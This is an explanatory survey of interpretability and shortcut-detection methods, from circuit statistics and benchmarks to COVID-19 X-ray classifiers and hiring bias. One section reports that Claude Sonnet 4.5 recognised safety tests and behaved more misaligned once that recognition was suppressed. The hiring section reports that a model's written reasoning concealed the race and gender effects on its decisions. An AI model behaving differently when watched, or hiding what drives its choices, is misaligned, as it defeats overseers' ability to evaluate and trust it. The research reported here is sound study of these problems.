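The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict. It ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last one, at rank k, whose p-value is no more than k × 0.05/650. It accepts that result and all those ranked before it. The threshold for the tenth result is about 0.0008. Under standard conditions, this method limits false hits to an average of 5% of the accepted results, which is good enough for a shortlist of directions to test by patching.

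The number of tests should count everything the investigator tried, including layers, prompts and metrics that never appear in the paper. Only the investigator knows that number. A simple safeguard is to choose the most promising direction using half the data and test it on the other half.

Correcting for many tests also means that untrained controls require more random networks. With 100 random networks, p can't fall below 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires a p of about 0.0042 or lower. No layer could pass, however good the trained network was, and the investigator would need at least 239 random networks. Alternatively, the investigator can repeat the whole search on each random network, record only its strongest result, and compare the trained network's strongest result with these. This requires only one test, so 20 random networks can be enough.

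### Rival circuits and algorithms

A result can pass both checks and still be one of many explanations that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list the alternatives. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that matched its activations.

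They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interchange interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect alignments, including some for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

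These counts probably overstate the disagreement. In one published example, two interpretations of a circuit differ only in the last gate, which computes "not A" in one and "B and not A" in the other. The gates differ only when A and B are both 0, which never happens in that network. The task also has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence to rule out explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four tasks. But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

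More varied interventions can rule out some rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network in which two units, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, A alone and B alone. If the investigator sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network's output changes to 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both.

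This works because the investigator already knows which units to set. In a large network, finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem, and setting several units at once may create activations that no real input produces. If rival explanations remain, an honest investigator would report that any of them could be right.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests that don't require a list of every rival. Three of them set a high standard:

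- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Without the circuit, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Every connection in the circuit should matter. To judge this, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much it matters when they remove one of the added connections. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it matters no more than that.

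They tested two circuits that other researchers had compiled directly from short programs, and four that researchers had discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Matches the full model | Nothing relevant left without it | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
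| Completing a sentence with the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes each test when the researchers find no significant problem, so a pass may only mean that they had too little data to detect one. The Bonferroni correction also makes the third test easier to pass, because it makes unnecessary connections harder to detect.

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the circuit for names, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

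An easier test is whether a circuit matches the model better than random circuits do. The researchers build each random circuit by adding paths between the input and the output until it reaches a chosen size. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of 100 sampled random circuits to show, at the 5% significance level, that it beats at least 90% of all random circuits. The circuits for names and years passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the full model. They are clearly not arbitrary collections of parts, but they may not be unique, because a sample of 100 random circuits could easily miss another that works just as well.

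Shi and colleagues also found that a large drop in performance after removing a circuit can be misleading. For names and years, replacing the circuit's activations with those from altered sentences reduced performance more than replacing the whole model's activations. The effect disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. An investigator who reported only the drop from removing the circuit could not have noticed this.

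### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can also check a method by using it on a network whose mechanism they already know, as with the compiled programs. The mutation that Miller and colleagues planted for P-NET to find served the same purpose.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to complete sentences with the right name using a known circuit, as part of their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Each method being tested ranks the model's connections by importance, and its score measures how well the ranking separates connections in the circuit from the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

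The benchmark also covers four ordinary language models and four tasks: completing names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit C recovers:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the logits of the two competing answers, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced by its value from an altered input or another substitute. Researchers had used such scores for two different purposes, so Mueller and colleagues defined two measures. Each uses circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections:

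performance ratio = area under the curve of f

distance from the model = area between the curve of f and 1

In the earlier example, helpful heads added 6 to the logit difference and negative heads subtracted 2. If the difference is 0 with everything replaced, a circuit with only the helpful heads has f = 6/4 = 1.5. Leaving out the negative heads raises the performance ratio, which is useful to someone looking for whatever helps the model succeed, but it also increases the distance from the model, because the circuit omits something the model does. Measuring circuits of several sizes makes it less likely that an incomplete circuit will look complete by coincidence.

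In the benchmark's published results, attribution and mask optimisation methods were best at finding circuits. *Attribution* methods estimate the effect of each patch from the model's gradients instead of running every patch separately, and *mask optimisation* methods learn which connections to keep. The benchmark also tests whether methods can find the variables of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best on that test, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

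Distributed alignment search does well partly because it trains on interchange interventions, which the benchmark also uses to score methods. The private test set for the name task uses new names and objects, which guards against memorising particular words but not against parasite features. The poor result for sparse autoencoders is harder to dismiss, and it fits later evidence that neurons are often usable units.

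Planted mechanisms are also tidier than natural ones. Both compiled programs passed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, but none of the discovered circuits did. A method may do well on a planted circuit and badly on a real network with backup heads and overlapping features. Rankings can also change between benchmarks, as they did between CEBaB and LIBERTy. Finding a planted mechanism is an easy test, so a method that fails it deserves little trust.

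### Stating the assumptions

The remaining check is to compare the claim with the evidence. Two audits from 2026 suggest that researchers often don't do this themselves. Joshi and colleagues used Pearl's three levels to compare the wording of 186 claims, from 50 papers about the internals of models, with the evidence for them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the evidence supported. In a typical case, researchers run a patching experiment, which gives evidence about an intervention, and then claim to have found "the circuit", which suggests that there is only one.

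The figure is less precise than it looks. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications, with some human checking. When seven language models repeated the task from fixed instructions, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%. The models' agreement on the strength of the wording was 0.56 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), short of the researchers' preset target of more than 0.6.

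The rules were also strict. "The model encodes X" counted as a claim at the highest level, although a checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. A paper that used "the circuit" in its abstract and acknowledged alternatives later still counted as overstating its result. When the researchers excused claims that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47%. They present the audit as evidence of ambiguous language, not of false findings, and it supports no stronger conclusion.

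Lin and Liu's audit of 30 papers found no section on assumptions in any of them, but it relied on abstracts. The two coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, scoring 0.26 on a similar scale. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise. But coders who haven't read the main text could disagree just as much about a paper that states its assumptions clearly. Their earlier audit of ten papers is better evidence because it included searches of the main text, although only one person did the coding.

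Lin and Liu recommend that a paper say whether its claim is causal, list the assumptions that the claim needs, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. This recommendation doesn't depend on the exact numbers. For the circuit that completes names, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such lists could become a formality, but requiring a test makes that less likely.

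| Method | Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway | Add the unnatural part of the patch to ordinary runs and see whether the output changes |
| Distributed alignment search | The map finds the variable and doesn't create it | Run the same search for an algorithm that is clearly false |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the network's own units | Train dictionaries of other sizes and see whether the features split or disappear |
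| Probe followed by deletion | The deletion removes the concept and little else | Train a new probe afterwards, and delete the same number of random directions |
| Shapley values with a causal graph | The arrows in the graph are right | Recalculate the scores with other plausible graphs |

### Whether practical success is enough

Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by what people can do with it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal, and tries the simplest methods first.

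One of its examples comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to obtain a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The result was useful even though they only partly understood how the model recognised tests.

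The team spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but later concluded that it had learned little from the reconstruction scores. It learned more by testing whether the autoencoders' features make better probes for unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly don't.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task may not carry over to new conditions. Two internal explanations can both predict success on the proxy even if only one predicts success on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and steering that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning about its own approach. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

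Practical results need the same controls as other findings. Subtracting a direction from Sonnet 4.5's activations might have changed its behaviour for reasons unrelated to recognising tests. The team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. A natural control is to subtract random directions of the same size. If these also raised the rate to 8%, the original result would provide little evidence about the effect of recognising tests.

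Both sides want methods to work outside the conditions in which researchers developed them. Google DeepMind's approach is to test methods under new conditions. This is usually more practical than proving that an explanation is unique, which nobody can yet do for a large model. But researchers can't run tests on models that don't exist yet. To control those models, they have to assume that something about the mechanism will stay the same, and they can't learn what that is from a good score on today's models.

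## Finding shortcuts in real classifiers and language models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. This is an extreme version of the two-hospital example, because any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the film, predicts the label perfectly.

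### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in X-rays to see what the networks learned. Their main data set combined 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The networks' predictive performance fell by half on X-rays from Spain.

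This drop is correlational evidence that the networks relied on something specific to the original sources. It doesn't identify what that was, and it could have other causes. For example, the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients with the disease may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Simpler networks did no better on outside data.

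To find candidate shortcuts, the researchers made saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, or the shoulders. They also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look like positive ones, and the reverse. The generator made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease would, but it also changed the side markers and the borders. It learned only from the data, so its edits show what distinguishes the two sources, not what the classifiers use. When the researchers ran the classifiers on the edited images, the predictions reliably switched, so the edits must include some drivers. But this test can't separate the effect of the markers from that of the lungs.

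DeGrave and colleagues then edited single factors by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log odds of COVID-19 (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. For the negative image, only four of these swaps had a larger effect than swapping the marker (p = 0.005). They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, and the log odds rose by 6.57.

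These edits are the study's best causal evidence. They show that the marker and the shoulders drove the networks' predictions on particular images, but not how much of the networks' overall accuracy depended on them.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that most of the performance came from shortcuts. Half of it disappeared on outside data, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that work in both places. Patient position is a good candidate, because it differs between positive and negative images in both data sets and the shoulder edit changed the output. The evidence for the patient's sex is weaker, because it shows only that networks can learn to detect sex from X-rays at both sites, not that the COVID-19 classifiers used it. The researchers' conclusion is therefore plausible, but they did not measure the total share that came from shortcuts. They are right to warn that a model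 can do well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut.

Checking the data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model takes fewer resources than checking the model afterward. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers designed to detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positive images from negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same property as a shortcut. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

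A clean result applies only to the properties tested. BIMCV, one of the three clean collections, had supplied the Spanish positive images for DeGrave and colleagues. They trained new networks on these images and negative images from another Spanish collection, but the networks still did poorly on outside data.

### Generated counterfactual images

Editing X-rays by hand is too slow for thousands of images. *RoentMod* describes an image generator that adds a disease to a real X-ray from a written prompt. Radiologists checked 800 edited images and judged 93% realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two diseases.

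They used the generator to test four existing models that each detect several diseases. Adding one disease changed the models' scores for all the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. The researchers take this as a sign that the models treat any visible illness as evidence of other illnesses.

But the generator has a similar fault. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart that nobody had requested in 92% of the images with added lung fluid and in 35% to 50% of those with other diseases, so a model that gives these images a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct. The researchers partly allowed for this by comparing the models' scores with how often radiologists saw each combination. The result for hernias is more convincing, because the generator rarely added unrelated diseases of that kind.

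They then trained a new model on about 65,000 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. It separated ill from healthy patients 3% to 19% better in internal tests than an existing model trained on real X-rays from the same archive, and 1% to 11% better in external tests for five of six diseases. Some of this gain may come from having more training images. Adding the same number of unedited synthetic images instead would help to measure how much. The new model also learned a reverse shortcut. Because each synthetic image had only one requested disease, the model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

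With RoentMod, someone has to choose which disease to add. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* instead starts from the classifier's own decisions:

1. An image generator makes a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's decision.
2. A "teacher" who knows the subject compares the two images and judges whether the relevant feature changed.
3. If it didn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
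4. The investigator retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

Suppose a classifier that should detect blond hair relies partly on gender, because few of its training photos show blond men. The generator may reverse the classifier's decision about a blond woman by turning her into a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the teacher labels the new photo "blond" and it is added to the training data. The edit is causal evidence because it changed the classifier's decision. Nobody has to suspect gender in advance, because the teacher only needs to know what blond hair looks like.

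Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested this on five data sets, including tissue slides in which a hospital's scanner and staining can predict cancer. They also use the teacher to decide when to stop. Ordinary validation accuracy can be misleading, because the validation images often contain the same shortcut. They instead measure

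feedback accuracy = edits that the teacher accepts / all edits

For large experiments, a model trained on data without the shortcut replaced the human teacher. This makes the results reproducible, but that model has information that a real investigator would lack.

Delzer and Bender's (2026) *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared this method with four others on small data sets in which the shortcut almost always predicted the label. Two of the alternatives don't use explanations. *Group DRO* concentrates training on whichever group the model handles worst, and *deep feature reweighting* retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Both researchers had worked on that method, so an independent comparison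 would be more persuasive.

All four alternatives need labels for which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels automatically by grouping similar saliency maps, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were rare. Rare exceptions also made it hard to choose a method's settings, because the validation data contained too few of them.

### Searching for an unknown shortcut

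Researchers can only grade a search for unknown shortcuts if they know which shortcuts are present. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut appeared in the images of a single class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

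They first used an intervention to check that the network had learned the shortcut. They took images that the network had assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and measured how often the answer changed to the planted class. If it changed more than 85% of the time, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. Normal networks had to score below 10% for all three shortcuts.

They then tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, *concept scores* (which measure how sensitive the output is to a concept that the user names) and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. For the tag on hand X-rays, they compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, but maps from networks that ignored it scored 0.46 to 0.61. Someone who saw only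 a map from a network that ignored the tag could easily and wrongly conclude that the network used it. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some of the participants that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median answers.

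| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Without a warning, saliency maps and concept scores lowered the median for the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model at 4. They raised some doubt, but not enough to make people reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues are therefore slightly too negative when they conclude that none of the explanations is effective when the user doesn't know what to look for.

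*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations can help detect unknown shortcuts. This is encouraging, but an investigator usually has only one model and may not know what a normal explanation would look like.

Recent systems have done better on planted shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The paper's system clearly described three of the four, but it described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms, although five planted correlations are too few to estimate an error rate.

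*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that combine images with text. Its method estimates how much the image and the text each contribute to a decision, then flags cases that look unusual compared with a reference population. In one test on medical data, a planted hospital token changed the main source of the decisions from the text (71.7%) to the image (77.7%). At a strict threshold, the method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of text shortcuts, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two data sets. A shortcut that is common in the reference population may not look unusual, so the method could miss it.

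*UNMASK* (2026) combines correlational screening with a causal test for text classifiers. Suppose the suspected cue is a film director's name, which usually appears in positive reviews. The method checks whether the classifier mislabels negative reviews as positive more often when they contain the name. Only cues with a significantly higher error rate go on to the more demanding test with counterfactual texts. This saves work, but the screening needs some negative reviews that contain the name, and there are none if the cue predicts the label perfectly, as in the COVID-19 data.

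### Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, designed a method called SHIFT for this worst case. They used a collection of short biographies called Bias in Bios. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could succeed by detecting either the profession or the gender. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then tried to remove its reliance on gender:

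1. *Find the features that drive the output.* The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. For each feature a, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the classifier's error m on a biography x: effect = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x). They used gradients to estimate many effects at once, and found 67 features with substantial effects.
2. *Judge which features are irrelevant.* They read texts that activated each feature and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged that 55 of the features had nothing to do with the profession. One, for example, responded to female words in biographies of women. They kept a feature that responded to words about nursing.
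3. *Remove the irrelevant features.* They set the 55 features to zero whenever the classifier ran.
4. *Retrain, if necessary.* They retrained the simple classifier on the same biased biographies, with the features still removed.
5. *Test on balanced data.* The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The first step gives causal evidence, although the effects are estimates. The judgements in the second step rest largely on correlations between features and texts, so a feature could have a misleading label. Testing on balanced data, where gender no longer predicts the profession, would reveal a serious mistake.

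In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier's answer would be right as a prediction of gender. The ideal is 50%. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
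| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best 55 neurons removed, using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Best 55 features removed, using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels. The concept bottleneck, a simpler method, gives the classifier only scores for how closely a biography relates to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement in accuracy.

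The poor result for neurons is weak evidence about MLP neurons, which later researchers found easier to interpret. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of the activations, including coordinates of the residual stream, which are not natural units of computation.

The study also doesn't compare SHIFT with the obvious alternative of deleting gendered names and pronouns from the biographies before training. Many of the 67 features detected those words, so deleting them might have removed much of the problem. SHIFT would still be useful for discovering that gender was the shortcut. However, gender is easy for a person to recognise, and a feature for a subtler shortcut might look relevant to the task or have no clear meaning.

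Later researchers turned SHIFT into a test of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human judge with a language model and introduced the score

S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before)

where A_before and A_after are the accuracies before and after removing features, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Applied to the profession results above, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86 for SHIFT without retraining. *SAEBench* (2025) includes this test in a larger benchmark and adds a data set of Amazon reviews.

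The choice of autoencoder can matter a lot. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) compared general autoencoders with ones specialised for a particular subject. In one comparison, SHIFT with retraining reached similar accuracy with both, at 93.1% and 93.4%. In another, accuracy was only 80.0% with the general autoencoders but 93.2% with the specialised ones, and the answers matched gender 68.8% and 52.1% of the time, respectively. Retraining can't repair the classifier if the autoencoder leaves gender information in place, because gender still predicts the label in the training data.

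*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography test with a different method for finding influential features and matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's results. This supports the general approach, but the evidence comes from the same task.

### Race and gender in hiring

Earlier studies of hiring gave language models pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or gender, and a simple instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove any bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests with more realistic prompts. They added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

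With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, despite the instructions against bias. The models consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. For Mistral Small, adding details about Meta raised the racial gap from 2 to 11 points. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but removing it made little difference for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three commercial models they tested.

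These gaps are average causal effects of the name, but they also depend on the rest of the prompt. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10%. This is another reason to be cautious about LIBERTy's finding that some models respond weakly to gender, since they may respond more strongly under a different prompt.

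Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written justifications where the gaps were statistically significant. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and found no acknowledgement of this in its reasoning. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, as in the loan study. But the model's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants, so chance can't explain all of them.

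To remove the bias, the researchers edited the activations of four open models. They used a separate set of artificial texts to find a direction for race and another for gender, from the difference between the average activations for the two groups. At every layer and word position, they then replaced the activation v with

v′ = v − Σ_d (⟨v, u_d⟩ − b_d) u_d

where u_d is the direction for attribute d, ⟨v, u_d⟩ is the activation's position along it, and b_d is the midpoint between the two groups. If white applicants average 3 along the race direction and Black applicants average 1, for example, everyone gets a value of 2. Setting the value to 0 instead worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, perhaps because 0 was far from their normal activations.

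The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models.

This is better evidence than a successful steering experiment, because the edit removed a difference that the models produced in ordinary runs. Repeating the edit with random directions of the same kind would help show that the effect is specific to race and gender.

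Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants connected with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those connected with Georgetown or Emory. The same edit reduced this gap. A college also signals prestige and region, so changing it doesn't isolate the effect of race. Race is a likely explanation because the edit used a race direction found in unrelated texts, but that direction may also carry information about related characteristics.

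### How the investigations compare

| Investigation | Did anyone need to suspect the shortcut first? | Did the repair hold on new data? | What did simpler methods achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | Not for the saliency maps, but the hand edits needed a candidate | The researchers tested no repair | Testing at other hospitals revealed a problem but not its cause |
| RoentMod | Yes, someone had to choose which disease to add | Yes, for five of six diseases | Models trained on more archives did better on outside data |
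| SHIFT | No, but someone had to recognise irrelevant features | On balanced biographies from the same collection | A concept bottleneck achieved about two thirds of the gain |
| Hiring | Yes, race and gender | Yes, on real CVs and college names | Instructions against bias failed in realistic prompts |

Most of these shortcuts were easy to guess. Researchers had already found hospital markers in pneumonia classifiers, and hiring audits usually test for race and gender. The position of the shoulders is a better example of a discovery, because a saliency map suggested it and an edit to the image then confirmed that it could change the output. Correlational methods are useful for finding more possible shortcuts in this way, as long as an intervention then tests them.

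The hiring edit has the best evidence of working on new data, because its directions came from artificial texts and it worked on real CVs. However, the researchers tested only two racial groups and two genders, mainly on information technology CVs, and left out detailed job descriptions. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so a company that uses a commercial model through its public interface can't apply it.

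Rebalancing the data or retraining the last layer is a sensible first step when investigators already know the shortcut and have enough examples that don't follow it. Penalising the shortcut during training requires similar knowledge. SHIFT and counterfactual knowledge distillation are more useful when such examples are rare or nobody knows what the shortcut is, but someone must still be able to recognise an irrelevant feature when they see it.
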